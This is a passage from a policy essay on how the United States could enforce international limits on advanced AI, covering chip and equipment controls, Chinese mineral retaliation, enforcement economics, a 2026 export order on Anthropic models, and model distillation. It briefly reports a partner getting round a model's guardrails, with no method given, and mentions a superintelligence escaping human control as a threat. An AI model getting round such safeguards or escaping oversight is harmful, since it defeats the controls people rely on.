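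Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that some of this support may be shallow or cynical. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on superintelligence, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly. The NPT is an example of such enforcement, and it left both superpowers' arsenals alone.

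Under the NPT, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped other states from getting the bomb while building thousands more themselves. They capped some of their own weapons in separate agreements from 1972 onwards, long after both had large arsenals. A deal in which the United States and China keep the most advanced AI from everyone else would resemble the NPT. The nuclear precedent is weaker support for a deal in which both also stop their own progress, as MIRI proposes, because they would have to restrain themselves from the start, which the nuclear powers did only partly and much later.

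The shared interest was also slow to appear. Nearly 19 years passed between the first Soviet test and the signing of the NPT. If Coe and Vaynman are right about the cause, Washington and Beijing might not cooperate until they saw advanced AI making their own partners harder to control. If Nuti is right, they would first have to accept that neither could win. A government that still expected a decisive lead would have little reason to accept that, and a fast race might end before either condition was met.

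American enforcement against third countries would work only if China refused to replace whatever the United States withheld, even when supplying it would gain China customers and allies. China would not have to punish anyone itself. The Soviet Union often passed up such gains because it feared a nuclear West Germany more than it valued another client. For China to do the same, its leaders would need to fear advanced AI in other countries' hands at least as much as they wanted to loosen those countries' ties to Washington.

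## What could the United States deny to other AI developers?

The United States can withhold advanced chips, the machines that make them, and access to the data centres that already hold them. Most countries have no substitute for any of these. China has some substitutes, and it also controls materials that American industry needs. The United States also depends on its allies, because American companies do only part of the work of making a chip.

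### Who controls the supply of chips?

An AI chip combines logic circuits, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Chips from the American company Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. But the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

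| Step | Leading suppliers | Whose consent Washington needs | China's substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | No foreign government's | Huawei's Ascend chips |
| Lithography | ASML | The Netherlands | Older machines it already owns |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC, with about half TSMC's transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK Hynix | South Korea | CXMT, about two generations behind |

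In theory, the United States can act without its allies' consent. Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, it claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. But using that authority against an ally has serious drawbacks, as a dispute over ASML shows.

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers switched to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which they could still buy. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that they bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 of these machines probably run in China today. Chinese engineers can use them to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend chips, by exposing each silicon wafer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects.

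The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to match American restrictions. If they refused, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also stop companies from servicing machines already in China, which may be the most effective measure the United States has left. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), China's main memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but yields at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

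The Dutch government rejected the bill in November and insisted that export decisions belong to each country. ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China, and its finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut total revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Critics add that Chinese engineers might respond by taking the machines apart and copying them.

### How far behind is China?

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips go. It estimates that since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An older Epoch AI count, which covered only computing clusters and ran to May 2025, put China's share at 15 percent. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent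 of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located.

China's own production is growing from a low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model that first shipped in 2022, while Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range. The largest of its data centre projects that outsiders have studied, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

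High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is Huawei's main bottleneck. By Epoch AI's estimates, about a third of the Ascend chips made in 2026 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile will run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

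Smugglers also bring finished chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Public allegations alone add up to almost 300,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Trade statistics are also consistent with smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

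With a gap this large, chip controls can help the United States stay ahead, but keeping China below a fixed limit is much harder. An H100 working at about 40 percent of its rated speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Huawei's output for 2026 is 880 times that many. Even if all smuggling and American chip sales to China stopped, China could still break the limit with its own chips.

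### From closed accounts to air strikes

Rented computing power is probably the easiest thing for the United States to deny. A cloud provider can close a customer's account in a day and reopen it if the customer complies, but nobody can recall a chip after selling it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer those buyers towards cloud services, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres that are easy to track. It would also make more countries dependent on the companies that own those data centres.

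The United States has restricted access to its chips only loosely. In April 2026, its rules still generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China. The Commerce Department has since closed one such loophole, though exemptions remain. In June 2026, it also told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, a step towards withholding models as well as hardware.

Chip controls cost more, because American companies lose sales and the target may retaliate. They also work gradually, since a country keeps the chips it has, but those chips soon make up a small part of the world's total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, a country that held 10 percent of it and received nothing more would hold 4 percent after one year and less than 2 percent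 after two. When chips are scarce, American companies lose little by refusing one buyer, because they can sell to others. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argues that scarcity gives the United States greater leverage.

Secondary sanctions punish companies in third countries for trading with the target. They can close routes that chip controls leave open, but they antagonize governments whose help Washington needs. They also subject companies to conflicting laws. Under decrees that Beijing issued this year, a foreign firm that backs out of a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment, so a company like ASML might have to choose which country's rules to violate.

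Sabotage is riskier still. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high in a stand-off like MAIM. Such a stand-off also needs security around AI projects that is strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see these projects well for now, because frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

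Military force carries the greatest risk. A strike on a data centre might ruin a project that had no spare chips, but it would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. A strike on China could lead to nuclear war. A war that spread to Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories, might also cut off everyone's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply, but American AI companies would still lose the factories that make nearly all their chips.

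### Is AI easier or harder to police than uranium?

AI computing power is in some respects easier to control than nuclear technology. Large data centres, like enrichment plants, are hard to hide, and they contain most of the world's AI computing power. Many countries mine uranium, but only a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Barnett points out that new methods of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a country that loses access cannot quickly build its own supply.

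Enforcement gets harder once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the model takes only a few. The weights of the best openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and compare it with a plant's records, and a government that ships its stock abroad no longer has it, but a government that hands over a model can keep a perfect copy. Ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so even a government that destroyed every copy could not prove it had done so.

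Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a dangerous project needs, perhaps faster than Scher and colleagues assumed. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would then take 10²² in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or in less than 14 months at the fastest. The MIRI draft would not monitor a run just below 10²² FLOP, and 16 H100s, its limit for an unmonitored cluster, could complete one in about 18 days. Bomb-makers have had no comparable help, because physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a weapon.

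AI's civilian uses make violations harder to recognise. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has specialised uses and visible infrastructure, but military and civilian AI are deeply entangled and often work the same way. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies agree on ways to mark military systems, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. That might make military AI easier to identify, but it would not reveal a civilian company training a superintelligence.

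Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief, plan a phishing campaign and help design a protein. They also expect China to cheat on any treaty. They want the United States to deny China and its partners everything it can, including chips, cloud access and skilled workers, and to press its allies to do the same. But they admit that the United States polices its existing controls poorly, citing at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services, and Chinese customers who reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft after OpenAI had nominally barred them. Denial doesn't require China's consent, but enforcing it still requires finding out where the chips are and who is using them.

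Finally, governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas private companies, most of them American, lead the development of AI. Companies that sell chips or computing time to foreigners lose revenue when Washington stops them. If the limit also applied at home, American developers would have the most to give up. No American company had a comparable stake in opposing the NPT. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political power and lobby against restraint, perhaps with the help of their own persuasive AI systems.

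### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett mainly asks whether governments will still be able to stop frontier AI if they come to see it as an unacceptable risk. He assumes a regime like the MIRI draft's and identifies 15 developments that could make it unworkable. They fall into four groups: loss of control over hardware, training limits that no longer work, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. He also judges how easily governments could undo each development.

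| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new AI methods, including longer computation by models already trained; the creation or release of a dangerous model; the release of a model that can survive on its own |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; more widespread chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
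| Possible | Tampering with monitoring equipment; company influence; refusal of inspections; unwillingness to punish violators |

Some of these developments make others worse. Untracked chips matter more when algorithms improve, because a hidden cluster can then train a more capable model. Distributed training, which joins many small clusters over the internet, would also let hidden chips train more capable models. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But a capable opponent might hide the traffic, and lower limits would require governments to inspect far more sites.

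If a model could automate AI research, restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective. Relatively few people can currently advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. A model that could do their work could run anywhere with enough chips.

Barnett thinks governments would get no clear warning before it was too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, requiring new ones to report their location in order to function, and keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections.

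Barnett's categories are judgments with no probabilities attached, but they show a weakness in any plan that relies on enforcement abroad. A dominant power can mainly supply deterrence, and Barnett counts a lack of deterrence among the problems that governments could still fix. The developments he considers almost irreversible are most likely to begin with the leading developers, most of which are in the United States. If an American company trained and then lost a catastrophically dangerous model, American control over foreign chip supplies would do little to contain it.

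### What China can withhold in return

China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). These metals go into the powerful magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and guidance systems. China also supplied 99 percent of the world's gallium that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Gallium is essential for some power electronics and radio chips.

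Beijing has used these shares to counter American chip controls. In December 2024, shortly after Washington tightened its rules on chip technology, China restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced a much broader rule, under which a foreign company would need Chinese permission to export a product made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of its value. The United States claims similar authority over goods made abroad through its Foreign Direct Product Rule.

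President Trump responded by threatening a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). At a summit in Busan at the end of October, China suspended the new rule for a year. The United States reportedly agreed in parallel to delay its "Affiliates Rule", according to *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Clark Hill. That rule was meant to curb evasion by extending export restrictions to foreign subsidiaries half owned by blacklisted companies. China's threat to mineral supplies had helped to postpone it.

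In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of key materials, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Pauly's advice that coercers keep a separate penalty for each demand applies here. Once Washington had eased chip restrictions in exchange for minerals, China had reason to think that it could bargain the restrictions away again, and that the United States might reimpose them in an unrelated dispute.

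The truce has continued through short extensions. China's pause on the October 2025 rules now lasts until 10 January 2027, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony remains suspended until 27 January. Exporters still need licences, and China still prohibits sales for American military use. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) notes that China also kept its April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths when it suspended the later rules. Beijing can therefore tighten supplies by approving fewer licence applications.

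China's leverage works faster than America's. A factory that can't buy magnets stops when its stocks run out, while an AI developer that can't buy new chips can keep training on its old ones and fall behind gradually. In a confrontation over an AI limit, Chinese retaliation might hurt the United States well before chip controls slowed a Chinese project enough to matter. If the US government expected this, it might not start the confrontation.

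Both countries are trying to end their dependence. New Western sources of gallium and similar materials are probably years away from producing meaningful amounts. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's technological chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, though they say the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains this figure. If Western countries find new mineral supplies before China catches up in chips, American leverage will grow for a time.

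### Small states and China

American leverage over China is already shrinking in one respect, because China relies less on chips that Washington can withhold. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, partly because official Nvidia exports had paused. But SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. A new American rule could also reverse some of the shift. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule allows sales of up to a million of Nvidia's H200 chips.

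Most other countries are in a weaker position. Countries outside the United States and China together have about 18 percent of the world's AI compute, and few of them make any part of an advanced chip. A government that wanted to train a frontier model would usually have to buy American-designed chips or rent them from an American company, and it would have no monopoly on minerals to use in retaliation. Allies that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, are exceptions because Washington needs their factories.

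A cut-off could therefore stop a small state from starting a large training project, without sabotage or force. It would not stop the state from running a model that someone else had already released. China could also shelter a client state, as it sheltered North Korea. China has too few chips to replace Nvidia as the world's supplier, but one client would not need many. A gift of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 1 percent of Huawei's output for 2026, and the recipient could use them to reach MIRI's training ceiling in three days.

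## Does using that leverage wear it out?

American leverage over AI could shrink for two reasons. First, any given level of AI capability gets cheaper to reproduce over time, whatever the United States does. Second, countries that lose access to American technology, or fear they might, look for other suppliers, so each cut-off could leave the United States with less leverage next time.

### Why a ban gets harder to enforce

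Developers spend more each year to train the world's best model, but the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Falling costs are a serious problem for an AI limit because it targets a fixed capability.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is an early example. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) cites an estimate that the computation used to train it in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more computation than GPT-3.

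*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, analyzes how this trend affects an enforcer. In its framework, each actor compares the value of a dangerous capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, but the regime tolerates access for only some of them. The enforcer therefore has more actors to watch and obstruct, and the work may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain.

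The table below illustrates these steps with invented numbers. The cost of reproducing the capability falls by two-thirds each year, the regime tolerates three holders, and the enforcer spends $20 million a year on each actor it has to stop.

| Years since the first demonstration | Cost to reproduce | Actors willing to pay | Actors to stop | Yearly cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 million | 3 | 0 | $0 |
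| 1 | $300 million | 8 | 5 | $100 million |
| 2 | $100 million | 20 | 17 | $340 million |
| 3 | $33 million | 50 | 47 | $940 million |

An enforcer with $500 million a year copes for two years and fails in the third, although nobody has relaxed a rule. If export controls triple the cost of reproducing the capability, every row arrives a year later, and the enforcer fails in the fourth year instead. This is why Sytsma concludes that such controls delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently.

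The extra year comes from actors close to the point of indifference. In year one, the controls deter five actors that would pay $300 million but not $900 million. They would not deter a government willing to pay almost anything, and the governments that enforcers worry about most may be in that position.

Sytsma also recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. A chip-tracking system might cost $300 million a year to run, plus $1 million for each actor it has to stop. It would be wasteful in year one, but in year three it would cost $347 million instead of $940 million. The enforcer could afford it for up to 200 actors.

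According to Sytsma, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. In the example, the technology keeps getting cheaper and drawing in new actors, the cost of enforcement rises with the number of actors, and the budget does not keep up. A government can improve its enforcement methods or increase its budget, but it has little control over how fast the technology gets cheaper. The example is much simpler than a formal model, so its conditions may not match Sytsma's exactly.

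He wants governments to use the time they gain to build defences and to control whatever an attacker needs besides the AI. Someone planning a biological attack, for instance, would still need laboratory materials, which may stay scarce after the model is widely available. This advice works better against misuse of AI than against the danger that most concerns MIRI, which is that a superintelligence could escape human control and cause a catastrophe by itself. In that case, there might be nothing scarce left to control.

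### Who a cut-off delays

A cut-off delays a state only if the state cannot get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this for developers deciding whether to release a model openly, and the same reasoning can be applied to chips. Suppose a model is worth 10 to any state that has it, and that China has a 90 percent chance of finding or building a substitute by a certain date, compared with 20 percent for a small state. If the developer withholds the model, China's expected value is 9 and the small state's is 2. Releasing it would add only 1 for China but 8 for the small state.

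So withholding the model mostly holds back the small state, even if China was the reason for withholding it. Releasing the model isn't necessarily safer, though. That would close the gap between the two states but also make both more capable, and according to the paper, total risk can rise as the gap narrows. An enforcer worried mainly about small states and terrorists could reasonably accept a policy that barely affects China.

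Users who lose access may also switch to AI that the enforcer can't monitor. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between governed and ungoverned ways of getting AI, and when making one of them harder or more expensive to use backfires. Suppose 90 companies use AI through American providers and 10 run open models, whose weights anyone can download. If Washington cuts off 30 of the 90, and 20 of those download an open model while the other 10 stop using AI, the number of companies using AI that no American provider can monitor rises from 10 to 30.

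When a customer moves from a provider's service to a downloaded model, the enforcer loses both its leverage and its best source of evidence. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a developer serving its own model can see what customers ask, who they claim to be, where their requests come from and how those requests change over time. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an opinion piece in favor of dropping export controls that miss their aims, likewise argues that companies providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse.

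### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless it had an export licence. Mythos 5 was particularly good at exploiting security flaws in software, and Fable 5 was a version of it with extra guardrails for public use.

Gold reports in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government justified the order by saying a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's guardrails that unlocked Mythos-level capabilities. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic answered that the methods were simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. If Anthropic was right, anyone who wanted to misuse Fable already had substitutes, so the order could not have delayed them much.

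The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that Washington had put export controls on chips before, but never on an AI model. They argue that such a ban locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own companies' best models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. That overstates the problem, since many foreign-born engineers are American citizens, but the ban would still have disrupted the companies' work.

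In late June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos to selected organisations that the government had approved. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports what Anthropic agreed to in exchange:

- to look for security risks and address them before they cause harm
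- to help develop standards for future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

The order therefore got commitments from an American company in 18 days, though Anthropic might have made some of them anyway. Its effect on foreign customers was less welcome. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that any business could run on its own hardware, and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

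Graylin and Rosenwasser present all three announcements as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been, but Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 almost ready before the order, because large models take a long time to train. So the order gave Z.ai a better sales pitch for a model it was already building.

Chinese models were also gaining customers long before June. On OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to models from many companies, Chinese open models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They published these figures on 1 July, so nearly all the growth must have come before the order could have affected it. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy* (MacCarthy 2026) cites a lower figure of just over a third for business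 use on OpenRouter. Neither figure includes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and some customers may have switched simply because the Chinese models were cheaper.

The order probably did more harm to trust. Foreign customers lost access without having broken any rule, and they could have done nothing to prevent it. In the enforcement game's terms, the United States raised q, the chance of punishment despite compliance. MacCarthy thinks foreign governments now see that American models have a "kill switch", and that Washington will struggle to persuade them to give up Chinese ones. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post encouraging customers to use open models so that they could control their own fate.

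How far this weakens American leverage depends partly on what China does. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. Countries that wanted the best AI would then have to choose between two suppliers that could each cut them off. They could keep using the open models they have already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind every year.

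### Why would China turn down better chips?

In January 2026, the United States made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X chips to Chinese commercial buyers. Officials began deciding licence applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* explains. Beijing then discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying the H200, even though it outperforms the Chinese chips available to them. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing wanted to push demand towards Chinese chipmakers.

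The chips on offer would have made a big difference. IFP estimates that the American rule allowed the sale of enough H200s to provide more computing power than Huawei was expected to produce in all of 2026.

Graylin and Rosenwasser take Beijing's reluctance as the clearest sign that China is not sprinting towards AGI, because a country that put speed above everything else would take the better chip. If so, an American threat is partly aimed at a race that China isn't running. But Beijing might be racing over a longer period, accepting weaker models for a few years to build an industry that Washington can't cut off. That would be sensible if it expected a confrontation later.

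Beijing may also have given up less than it seems, because Chinese developers had other ways to get American computing power. In February, a senior American official said the United States believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, a newer and faster generation of Nvidia chips. Other Chinese companies rented computing power abroad or carried their training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. Beijing could protect Huawei's market by discouraging official purchases while its best AI companies still got some of the chips they needed.

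Washington had treated H200 chips as valuable leverage, but when it offered to sell them, China was reluctant to buy. A threat to stop selling the chips carries little weight with a government that does not want its companies to buy them.

### How far behind are Chinese and open models?

Just Security estimates that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Many of the best-known open models are Chinese, so estimates for open models tend to be similar. Truth on the Market, for example, assumes that an open model can come close to the frontier within a few quarters.

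An average over several years cannot show whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing or shrinking. Graylin and Rosenwasser say it has narrowed, and they place models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers at or near the frontier. The size of the gap also depends on the test. CNAS finds that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, than on ARC-AGI, which uses abstract puzzles. Popularity is weaker evidence than test results, since a cheap model can win customers without being the best.

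A seven-month lag is also a larger gap when progress is fast. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates, a developer seven months behind would have half the leader's capability in software and about 38 percent of it in cybersecurity. Those differences could matter in a conflict, but they would be of little help to an enforcer that wanted to keep a rival below a fixed level, because the rival would reach that level seven months after the leader.

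### Did chip controls slow China down?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls backfired. They say the gap narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions, and that the restrictions may have caused this by forcing China to build a cheaper, more self-sufficient industry and give its models away.

Defenders of the controls point to the large American lead in computing power. CNAS says the controls have left China with a "large and growing deficit". Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, testified that the shortage of advanced chips is the central bottleneck stopping China from overtaking the United States in AI. On this view, China is close behind despite the controls and might be ahead without them.

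Defenders say China stays so close with so few chips through smuggling, rented computing power and distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Many companies do this legitimately, often with their own models. But in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

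CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. An equal share for each company would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that, by Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model. The actual shares were far from equal, since MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. CNAS reasons that companies in such a competitive market would not go to this trouble unless it benefited them. That is a fair inference, but we can't tell from it how much of their progress came from distillation, or whether they would have stopped distilling if they had more chips.

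Most of the facts in this dispute fit both accounts:

| What people have observed | If the controls backfired | If the controls worked |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are only months behind | Scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient | China would be level or ahead with more chips |
| Chinese developers smuggle chips and distil American models | The controls leak too much to matter | The shortage hurts enough to be worth evading |
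| Beijing discourages H200 purchases | Denial taught China not to rely on American chips | Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway |
| Huawei is making more AI chips | The controls gave it customers | It still produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia |

CNAS explains why it is hard to separate these causes. To measure the effect of distillation, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not separate the causes either. Chinese developers may do well on software tests because software skills are easy to distil, or because they chose to spend their limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

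Researchers also can't observe how China would have developed if it could have bought chips freely. There is good evidence that the controls reduced China's computing power, since China has much less than the United States and Chinese companies go to great lengths to get more. It is plausible that the controls widened the gap between Chinese and American models, but that claim rests on inference, as does the claim that they sped up Chinese self-sufficiency. China created a national fund to build up its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips, so some of what looks like a reaction to American pressure was already under way.

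Both sides could also be right about different periods. Chinese chipmakers might gain loyal customers and experience from the controls while Chinese AI developers fall behind for lack of chips. The controls would then weaken China while its own chips were scarce and strengthen it afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on when dangerous AI arrives, which nobody knows.

Stricter enforcement could improve the trade, at least for a while. Just Security proposes that the United States punish distillation in three phases, with clear conditions for lifting each penalty. The United States would first restrict exports to the three companies, then bar American cloud providers from supplying them with computing power for training, and finally cut them off from the financial system. Just Security also concedes that Chinese companies have found a way round every earlier restriction, sometimes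 by setting up new subsidiaries within weeks. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) judges that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

If distillation matters as much as CNAS believes, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. A pause by American developers would then also slow Chinese developers, who would have no better model to learn from. An American government that wanted a limit might therefore have more influence through its own restraint than estimates of the current lag suggest.

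### A penalty already in force

The United States designed its chip controls to stay ahead, which makes them harder to use for enforcing a limit on AI. Washington already restricts chip sales to China, although no agreed limit exists, so it cannot threaten to impose those restrictions as a penalty for breaking one. It can still threaten to tighten them, or offer to lift them in return for restraint.

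The threat of losing American chips gives China no reason to respect an AI limit if it would lose them anyway. A promise to restore sales in return for restraint would give it a reason, but only if Beijing believed the promise and still wanted the chips. Beijing may not believe it, because Washington has a habit of using chips as leverage in other disputes, and the H200 case suggests that China may no longer want them.

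The effect on enforcement also depends on what the United States does with the time its lead provides. Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen the American position in international negotiations. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives priority to turning AI breakthroughs into lasting strategic advantage before they spread to rivals. A target might see some point in waiting for an agreement if it expected the first policy, but it would have good reason to replace American technology as fast as it could if it expected the second.

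## Does enforcement by one power become hegemony?

A government that expected Washington to turn its lead into lasting control would object to the arrangement as hegemony, and not only to the size of the penalties. Critics of American enforcement already call it hegemony. They usually claim that the enforcer exempts itself from the rule, that it punishes some violators and spares others, and that its position becomes permanent. Any of these claims can be true without the others. An enforcer might obey its own limit and still overlook an ally's violation, or exempt itself openly and lose its dominance ten years later. A hegemon here means a state with a lasting position above the rules, so an enforcer must be both exempt and permanently dominant to count as one. The nuclear order has lasted for more than fifty years and offers some evidence on each claim.

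### An exemption with a promise attached

The NPT divides its members into two classes by date. Under Article IX, a state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so, and no country can gain that status by testing later. All five are now permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto penalties against itself.

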